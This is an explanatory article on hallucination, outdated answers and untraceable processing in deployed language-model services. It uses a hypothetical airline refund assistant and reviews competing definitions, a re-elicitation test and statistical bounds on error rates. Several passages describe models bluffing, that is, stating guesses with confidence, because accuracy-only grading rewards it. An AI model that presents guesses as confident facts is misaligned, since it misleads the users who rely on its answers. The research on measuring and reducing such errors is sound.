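# Hallucination, outdated knowledge and untraceable processing in deployed language-model services

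## How a language-model service produces an answer, and three ways it can fail

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Airlines, banks and software firms use these models in chat services that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. The organisation that runs such a service is called its operator, and it often uses a model trained by another company.

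Three failures of language-model services tend to appear together in the literature. A hallucination is a false statement that the service presents with confidence. An outdated answer was once true but no longer is. Processing is untraceable when nobody can establish which data and internal steps produced an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The differences between these failures depend on how the service produces an answer.

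### Predicting the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a plain-language guide for researchers. The model uses the text so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

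A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. The procedure, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it, is to divide the network's raw score for each token by the temperature, turn the results into probabilities, and sample. With raw scores $z_i$ and temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

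If the figures above are for a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to about 0.58 and the probability of "that" drops to about 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the four probabilities are closer together, ranging only from about 0.35 to 0.15. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and an engineer who later types in a customer's question may never see the reply the customer saw.

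The model answers a question the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and many mentions of Darwin. The software does not look the fact up or test whether it is true at any point in this loop.

### What training leaves in the weights

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A small model has under a billion of them, and the largest have trillions.

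Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, and developers add books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training continued on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it could handle.

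The weights also absorb facts during training. A model that reliably continues "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" with "Virginia Woolf" has in effect stored who wrote the book. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from its weights alone, without being given a document. Jurafsky and Martin note that such facts seem to be stored in the network's large feedforward layers, though this is only a rough location. A fact in the weights has no date attached and no pointer to the web page it came from, so someone who reads only the answer cannot determine the fact's provenance, meaning the documents from which it derives.

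Outsiders usually cannot search the training text for it either. According to Barolo, makers of proprietary models tend to publish a few basic facts, such as the size of the collection and its main sources, and keep the detailed composition private. Companies that release a model's weights publicly do not necessarily release the training data, and only a few projects publish everything.

Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024, so its training data didn't cover the ten months before release.

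A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers address this with post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where correct solutions earn a reward.

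Post-training can make a model more accurate, but the data used for it are not always accurate. One pair of responses in the textbook, adapted from a public dataset, concerns whether ketchup is a smoothie. The preferred response begins "I don't really know" and then says that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is false, but add that such pairs still seem to help as long as the preferred response is better than the rejected one.

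### The layers of a service

Once a model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed. The context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply, changes from one question to the next. It includes instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, and can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens in current models. The context does not alter the weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless the service supplies the same text again.

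A hypothetical airline allowed refunds for 90 days after purchase until March, when it cut the window to 30 days. In June, a customer asks the assistant on the airline's website how long the refund window is.

The service sends the model the operator's instructions, followed by the customer's question. The instructions are in a text called the system prompt, which the customer normally does not see. The airline's system prompt might tell the assistant to be polite, answer only travel questions and refer disputes to staff. System prompts can run to thousands of tokens, as the one for Anthropic's assistant Claude does.

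Many services then search a collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the service finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context, so that the model answers from them. For the airline, these would come from its policy pages. The search can also cover internal documents that were never on the public web, and so never in the training data. In some services, the model starts the search by generating a command that other software runs. The results go into the context and the model continues from there, sometimes alternating between search and generation for several rounds.

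The model generates its reply from everything in the context, including the passages. Its weights still affect the probability of every token, as do the passages, and the finished sentence does not show which of them mattered.

Before the reply reaches the customer, the operator may run an output check, a separate test of the finished answer. A simple check for the airline would compare any number of days in the reply with the current policy page and hold the reply back if they differ. The user interface then determines what the customer sees. It may show a link to the policy page or a warning that answers can be wrong, or it may show only the reply, even when the context included a passage from the policy page.

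The logs, which are the operator's own record, come last. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, treat accountability as partly a technical matter of tracing the origins of generated content and leaving "a clear audit trail". For the airline, that would mean storing the system prompt, the passages, and the model's version and settings with each question and answer. An operator that keeps only the question and answer loses most of this trail. Even a full log, which records the text that went into the model and the text that came out, does not explain the computation in between.

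### Where the list of three comes from

The grouping usually comes from a survey of RAG by Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023). Their abstract lists hallucination, outdated knowledge and "non-transparent, untraceable reasoning processes" as challenges for language models and presents retrieval as a promising solution.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, had already listed the same three problems in one sentence: a model's stored knowledge is hard to add to or correct, its predictions are hard to explain, and it sometimes hallucinates. The paper proposed pairing the model with an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, which people could read and replace. It grouped the problems to argue for a technique that promised to help with all three. The grouping is not evidence that they share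 a cause or that the technique helps equally with each.

Later authors still list hallucination and outdated knowledge, but they vary much more on the third item, untraceable processing. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats Gao and colleagues' list almost word for word. Ni and colleagues give "the lack of explainability" as the last item. Jurafsky and Martin instead list the model's lack of access to private documents, and mention traceability only as a benefit, since a user who sees the source passage can spot a wrong answer. By October 2026, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) lists static knowledge, hallucinations and poor factual grounding as the limitations that RAG addresses, and includes explainability among the problems still open.

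Retrieval lets a reader verify what the sources say, as *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues, but gives no assurance about how the model reasoned over them. The reader may also be unable to trace the training data or the document search, or nobody may have kept a log. "Untraceable processing" therefore describes the failure better than a term that covers only reasoning.

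### Three answers about a refund

Suppose the assistant tells the customer who asks about refunds in June that the refund window is 60 days, for a fee of 25 dollars. This answer is a hallucination, because the airline has never had such a rule. It reads like something an airline might publish, and the customer has no reason to doubt it.

Suppose instead that the reply is 90 days. That was correct in February, so the answer is outdated, which could have two causes. The model may have relied on what it learned in training from web pages older than the change. Or the airline may have left the old policy page in its document collection, where the search found it. The model would then have reproduced its source faithfully but still given a false answer. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) warns that retrieval can return outdated material and mislead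 the model.

Now suppose the reply is 30 days, which is correct, but the interface showed no source and the log holds only the question and the answer. The model may have used the new policy page, or it may equally have repeated another airline's rule from its training data or produced 30 because refund windows are often 30 days. The processing is untraceable because nobody at the airline can establish which of these happened. The customer wasn't harmed, but the airline has no grounds for expecting the next customer to get the right answer too.

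These failures can overlap. A reply that promised 90 days for a 25-dollar fee would combine an expired rule with an invented one. The boundary between hallucinations and outdated answers also depends on the definition. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, and a confident "90 days" in June is certainly false. The distinction is still useful to whoever has to repair the service, because they can find and delete the old page that an expired rule came from, but an invented rule has no such page.

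Untraceable processing makes both kinds of error harder to find. An engineer who sees "90 days" in a bare log cannot tell whether the search returned the old page, the search failed and the weights supplied the old rule, or the model made up a number that happens to match the old rule. Each of these causes needs a different repair, so the engineer does not know what to fix.

Correct answers can mislead in the same way. On one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. They counted this as an advantage, and it does improve accuracy, but a user who wanted to verify those answers would not have found them in any of the passages. The system also combined retrieved text with information stored in its weights within single sentences. When it wrote the titles of two Hemingway novels, a particular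 passage influenced the first token of each title, and after that the system seemed able to complete the title from its weights alone.

That system was small by today's standards, with 400 million weights in the part that wrote the text, but the difficulty persists in newer systems. To motivate a different design, *Evolve* (2026) describes an "ambiguous boundary" in existing systems between what the model holds internally and what the search supplied, and concludes that nobody can audit the knowledge base separately from the model.

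For the airline, the boundary between the policy page and the model's weights matters most when the policy next changes. If the airline tests the service in June with a question about refunds, the answer "30 days" will pass whichever source it came from. If the airline then shortens the window to 14 days, the answer can change as soon as the page does if it depends on the page, but will still be 30 if it depends on the weights.

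## What counts as a hallucination

Almost any definition would count the invented refund rule of 60 days for a 25-dollar fee as a hallucination, but researchers disagree about less obvious cases. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true. A claim that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

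### From unfaithful to untrue

According to Liu and colleagues, the term "hallucination" entered text generation through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then gave it a stricter meaning. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as containing a hallucination if it has any span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and inferences from the document are allowed, but an unsupported span counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

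In one study, three annotators checked four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, along with the sentence a BBC journalist had written to introduce each article. All three agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 77% of the journalists' sentences. The journalists had included background facts that the rest of the article did not repeat, but presumably had not made anything up.

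The systems' additions were much worse. Annotators checked them against Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% were wrong. One summary about the London mayoral election invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, but it also correctly added the year 2016, which the article did not give. Maynez and colleagues call true additions like the year factual hallucinations. They thought these were acceptable, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

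*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the two types that became standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a summary might say that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021 when the source article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. For example, the summary might add a remark about Chinese vaccine trials that the article never mentions.

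This scheme requires a source, and people who ask a chatbot questions often don't supply one. Ji and colleagues had already noted that work on question answering treated world knowledge as the source. By the following year, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reported that recent papers on large language models used "hallucination" only for false statements and unverifiable inventions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also extends the definition of "extrinsic" to include inconsistency with the training data, which a reader of the answer usually cannot check.

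*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the earlier two categories with factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. The survey's examples are the claims that Thomas Edison invented the telephone and that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the context, or the model's own reasoning.

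The second category is very broad. Its examples include a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital is Paris, and a model that works out 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. The first reply is true, and the second is an ordinary arithmetic mistake. If both are hallucinations, the word covers most of what can go wrong with a language model.

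### Three narrower definitions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They divide the set of plausible responses into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$, where an error contains at least one plausible falsehood. If $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the model assigns to each response, the error rate is the total probability of the errors:

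$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E}) = \Pr_{x \sim \hat{p}}[x \in \mathcal{E}]$$

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods" but acknowledge that they sidestep the difficulties of definition. Their mathematics works for any division of responses into valid ones and errors, so someone else has to decide where a vague or partly true response belongs. "I don't know" can count as valid, in which case a model that always gives that answer makes no errors.

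*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia. The definition makes theorems easier to prove, but it would count a true statement about an airline's refunds as a hallucination if Wikipedia did not contain it.

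Liu and colleagues try to bring all of these under one definition. Whoever measures hallucination must first specify a reference world model $W$, which settles what is true for the task. It can be a document, a database, the state of a game or the real world as recorded in some authoritative source. They must also specify a view, meaning the part of that world that the model can see, and a conflict policy $P$ for sources that disagree. A truth function $T$ then marks each claim as true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$ given in response to an input $x$, then:

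$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

In the Holmes example, the answer is a hallucination if $W$ is the passage and correct if $W$ is the real world. The definition requires the researcher to choose between them but does not determine which is right. It also does not count claims marked "unknown" as hallucinations. In one example, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia has no capital, so the capital is a hallucination. The model also made up the population, but that claim is marked "unknown".

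This formula is in some tension with its accompanying explanation. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the term for errors in the model's internal picture of the world, excluding cases in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound sure. But the formula depends only on the claims in the output, so it would count such a bluff as a hallucination if the claim were false. Kalai and colleagues, who compare models to students guessing in an exam, treat such bluffs as the central case.

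*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. A response counts as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, whatever the probabilities inside the model. The paper uses confidence rather than plausibility as the criterion because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent and plausible, so plausibility would rule out very little. A confident error is also more dangerous, since it gives the reader no reason to check.

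Liu and colleagues object to treating hallucination as mainly a matter of confidence. Suppose a software agent has to submit a form, but its picture of the web page lacks the "Submit" button. The agent can admit that it is unsure what to do, and the task still fails. This is a good argument against expecting caution to cure every failure, but a weaker one about what to call a hallucination, because an agent that admits it is stuck has not misled anyone.

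### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues also divide hallucinations into two types, according to whether the model can produce the right answer when someone asks the question differently. To test this, they take a question with a known answer and first ask it in its original wording. If the model answers correctly, the test ends.

If not, the tester asks again under many other conditions. The full version uses 30 paraphrases of the question, none of which adds a hint, and four instructions. Three of the instructions ask only for a short answer, and the fourth tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The tester also uses five ways of choosing tokens, from always taking the most likely one to sampling at a temperature of 0.7. This gives 600 combinations for each question.

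The tester then labels the question:

- If any condition produces the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The model seems to have the fact but applies it inconsistently.
- If no condition produces the correct answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. The fact is probably missing from the weights, or out of reach.
- If no condition produces the correct answer but at least one draws an expression of uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination.

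The name "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to say two, although they know that Noah built it.

The split matters in practice. If a different wording is enough to correct an error, the service may not need a new source of knowledge, but it probably does need one to correct a confabulation. Kim and colleagues found support for this when they re-evaluated 14 existing methods, which corrected semantic illusions far more often than confabulations.

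Each label applies to a question across all its wordings, so it may not describe an individual reply accurately. A model may give a confident wrong answer to the original question and say "I don't know" to one paraphrase out of thirty. If it never gets the answer right, the test records expressed uncertainty, although a customer who used the original wording would have received a confident error. Conversely, if a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers another wording correctly, the definition, taken literally, makes the original reply a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination.

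The instructions make a large difference. With only the three that ask for a short answer, 36% of the questions the models got wrong were classed as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. Adding the fourth, which permits the model to admit ignorance, changed these figures to 4% and 32%. So for most of the supposed confabulations, the model would admit ignorance at least once if allowed to.

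Lucky guesses may also explain some of the correct answers to questions labelled as semantic illusions. For these questions, typically only 17% of paraphrases drew a correct answer from one model and 13% from the other. A model that does not know an answer but has a 5% chance of guessing it will be right at least once in 30 independent attempts about 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give the answer away, but this does not rule out lucky guesses. They describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on knowledge that the model cannot reach, because extra paraphrases can only move questions out of that category. However, a lucky guess also moves a question out, even when the model lacks the fact.

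The test can be run with fewer than 600 combinations, because about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty (agreement was roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The main results come from two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answering short factual questions without documents. It is still unclear how well the split applies to long answers or to services with retrieval.

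### What researchers have been counting

The same paper audits 91 papers on text models, all with "hallucination" in the title and published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35%) defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 counted any factual error, even if the model stated it tentatively. Nineteen used the term for output unfaithful to a source, and the remaining four used it for output that contradicts itself.

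Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers before telling them about the new taxonomy. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample is small and self-selected, so the exact shares could easily be different in the field as a whole, but the wide gap is consistent with the audit. Much of the published evidence on hallucination probably mixes confident errors with replies that included a warning.

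### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the term because hallucinated text, like a hallucination, seems real and is hard to tell from the genuine thing. They add that the word had a positive meaning in computer vision, where researchers used it for filling in missing detail in an image. Critics usually object that language models do not perceive anything. Kalai and colleagues use the term but say the phenomenon "differs fundamentally" from the human experience.

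Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false stories that patients tell to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The term avoids the reference to perception and fits cases where a model lacks a fact and supplies another. Kim and colleagues reject it as a general term because it does not fit errors about things the model can get right when asked differently.

"Confabulation" has more than one technical meaning. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, confabulations are arbitrary answers that tend to change each time someone repeats the question. By Kim and colleagues' test, a model that always gives the same wrong birthday is confabulating, even though its answer never changes. If the model gives a different birthday each time and is right once, it counts as having a semantic illusion instead,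 although its answers do change.

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally sees the world correctly, and "confabulation" because it suggests that something unusual happens only when the model is wrong. They argue that a language model is built to produce text that looks like human writing, and that it does this in the same way whether the result is true or false. Their preferred term is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They think ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead.

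Their point about process is useful, since the same procedure samples both "60 days" and "30 days". Their claim that the model is indifferent to truth is harder to defend. Post-training rewards correct answers to some problems, so truth does affect the weights. Huang and colleagues also cite studies that found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its own statements are true. Kalai and colleagues add that producing one word at a time proves little, since human speakers do the same.

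"Bullshit" is a poor term for measurement because it describes how the model produces all of its text, true or false, and so doesn't distinguish the answers that an airline needs to correct. "Fabrication" would be better, and Kim and colleagues mention a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it. But Liu and colleagues are probably right that "hallucination" is now too established to replace, and defining it clearly matters more than finding a better word.

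### Hard cases

The table applies four definitions of hallucination to six replies about an airline's refund window, which was 90 days until March and is now 30. Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as output that the source does not support, Kalai and colleagues as a plausible falsehood, Liu and colleagues as output that is false in the reference world, and Kim and colleagues as a confident error.

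| Reply | Not supported by the source | Plausible falsehood | False in the reference world | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days", a lucky guess after the search returned an irrelevant page | Yes | No | No | No |
| "30 days", citing a section of the policy that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the grader checks only the number |
| "300 days", a faithful summary of a page with a typing error | No | Yes | Depends on the reference | Yes |
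| "90 days", from the weights, with no page in the context | No source to compare | Yes | Depends on the date of the reference | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps 60 days" | Yes | Unclear | Outside the definition | No |
| "You have 30 days", without mentioning that sale tickets are non-refundable | No | No | Only if implied claims count | No |

The lucky guess is true, so only the first definition counts it as a hallucination. A true answer can even contradict its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when its context says Google was founded in 2001. The paper classes this answer as an intrinsic hallucination, although it is correct.

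Whether the invented citation counts as a hallucination depends on what the grader checks. Kim and colleagues compare a short answer with a reference answer, so they would pass "30 days" without checking the section number. A customer in a dispute with the airline would care a great deal about that number.

For the page with the typing error, the reply "The policy page says 300 days" is true, but "You have 300 days" is false, even though the model reproduced its source accurately.

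Definitions of hallucination that rely on training data handle once-true answers poorly. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative to their own definition, in which a hallucination is text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They say their result covers this definition too, because they assume that the training data contain only valid statements. But "90 days" was valid when the airline published it, and it is now false though still grounded in the training data. Liu and colleagues address this by giving the reference a version, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. The answer is then true against the February policy and false against the one in force in June.

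Whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination is less settled than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues count both low-confidence answers and refusals to answer as expressed uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and leave phrases like "I would guess" for later work. Liu and colleagues treat "X is 70% likely" as a testable claim, but not "X is likely true".

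None of the four clearly covers the misleading omission. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a Merriam-Webster definition that does, because it includes responses that are "false or misleading". A customer with a sale ticket would say the same. But misleading omissions are hard to measure, because a checker would have to know what each customer needed to hear.

### A definition for deployed services

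For an operator, the most useful definition of a hallucination is a confident statement that is false or lacks support from the source it should rest on. The definition includes unsupported statements because the operator needs to know about a guess that happens to be true, since it means the search failed. Checking only for support would miss an invented answer from a service that uses no documents, as well as the 300 days that the assistant tells a customer to rely on.

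The operator has to decide what an answer "should rest on", and Liu and colleagues want researchers to make that decision openly. If the airline's assistant has to answer from the current policy page, a correct "30 days" that isn't based on that page is a hallucination. From a general chatbot with no documents, the same guess is a correct answer. A summary that someone reads as an account of a document should be judged only against that document.

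Confidence belongs in the definition because a customer who reads "I'm not sure, but perhaps 60 days" has a reason to check. But an operator could then bring its hallucination rate close to zero by starting every reply with "I may be wrong", and customers would soon stop noticing the warning. A hallucination rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of replies that expressed uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately.

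The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations is more useful for diagnosing hallucinations than for defining them. Applying it requires a known answer and at least ten more attempts at the question, while the customer sees only one reply. Omissions are best left out of the definition because they are a separate fault, and an answer that omits something may contain no false statement.

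By this definition, a confident answer of "90 days" in June is both outdated and a hallucination, and a study that counts all false answers together will include it.

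## Why models state things they do not know

A customer may ask an airline's assistant about a rule that is in neither the context nor the model's training text. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The result could be "I don't know", but it is often a specific number of days or dollars. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain this statistically. Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that influence whether it guesses or declines to answer.

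### Telling valid statements from errors

The statistical argument starts with pretraining. Kalai and colleagues assume training text with no falsehoods and ask whether the model would still produce errors. A model can avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting random passages of its training text. But neither would model the language as a whole well, which is the aim of pretraining.

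The argument compares generating text with an easier task called "Is it valid?" A classifier has to label a plausible statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are a uniform random sample of plausible errors, such as a wrong birthday for a named person.

Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ plausible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and an error otherwise. The theorem connects the two tasks:

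$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that the classifier mislabels.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid statements and errors among all plausible statements.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability of all statements above the $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ threshold according to the model with their total probability in the training source, and takes the difference.

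The proof in Kalai and colleagues treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model must have assigned that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The same error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to the classifier's error rate.

The model gives each valid statement that the classifier rejects a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so their total probability is at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. These statements may still be common in the training source. A calibrated model has to give the statements at or below this $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ threshold about as much total probability as the training source does, and any of that probability not given to valid statements goes to errors.

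For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test statements and $\delta$ is 0.02, then:

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \times 0.1 - \frac{1}{364} - 0.02 \approx 0.18$$

At least about 18% of the model's birthday statements would be false. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid reply for each person changes the middle term to 2/364, which lowers the bound by less than a third of a percentage point.

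The bound is high only where valid statements are hard to tell from errors. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely mislabels a misspelled sentence, and the theorem allows an error rate near zero. A birthday cannot be inferred from a person's name, so the classifier can do no better than chance on a birthday missing from the training text.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound for arbitrary facts like birthdays, where no pattern connects the question to the answer. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a set of possible ones. The training text consists of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With a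 probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest.

The singleton rate comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the singleton rate estimates how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text.

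Singletons need not cause any errors. Kalai and colleagues note in their proof that a model could memorise every answer in its training text, including those that appear once. The unavoidable errors are about facts missing from that text. Since training reveals nothing about these facts, the proof treats their correct answers as if they were chosen after training ended. The classifier is then wrong on about half of these questions, and multiplying by the factor of 2 in the first theorem gives the whole missing share.

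In the best-known example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem gives a smaller minimum, which depends on the number of training examples, $N$. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million. With ten thousand, the theorem gives no minimum above zero.

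The 20% is also a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions 50 people's birthdays once each and another 50 people's nine times each, half the people are mentioned only once, but the singleton rate is 10% because there are 500 mentions. The error rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so a service whose customers mostly ask about obscure matters could have a much higher error rate.

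Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer it has been given, and for each remaining question it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that response appears for the question in the training source and otherwise guesses at random. A calibrated model reproduces how often people admit ignorance, but the questions people cannot answer need not be the ones missing from the model's training.

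### How well the premises hold

Real training text is full of errors, so the first premise is false. If anything, this strengthens the result, because a model can repeat those errors as well as produce new ones.

The calibration premise is easier to challenge. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining because training reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error. If $\delta$ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some constant would lower the loss, so an easy improvement would remain. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, made its calibration worse. Deployed services use post-trained models, for which $\delta$ may be large, and the theorem may then not guarantee any errors.

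Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they raised the share of facts seen once from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound would require twice that increase for a perfectly calibrated model, but these models became less calibrated as the share rose.

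Next, Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated the models. Giving extra weight to as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This is good evidence that calibration contributes to hallucination, at least in small controlled settings. The numbers varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to predict hallucination rates.

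The third premise, that facts are arbitrary, fits birthdays and details from obituaries better than it fits refund windows. Many airlines might use 30 days, so a model could often guess right. If the only plausible windows were 30, 60 and 90 days, each question would have two wrong answers, so the term $2/m$ would equal 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Models also make errors that missing facts cannot explain. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

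Kalai and colleagues' clearest example of a poor model is letter counting. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters, a problem that more training text about rare facts would not have fixed. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

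### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models that have had no training beyond pretraining, contrary to the common claim that it is always inevitable. Their example is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so, as their theorem requires, it is badly calibrated.

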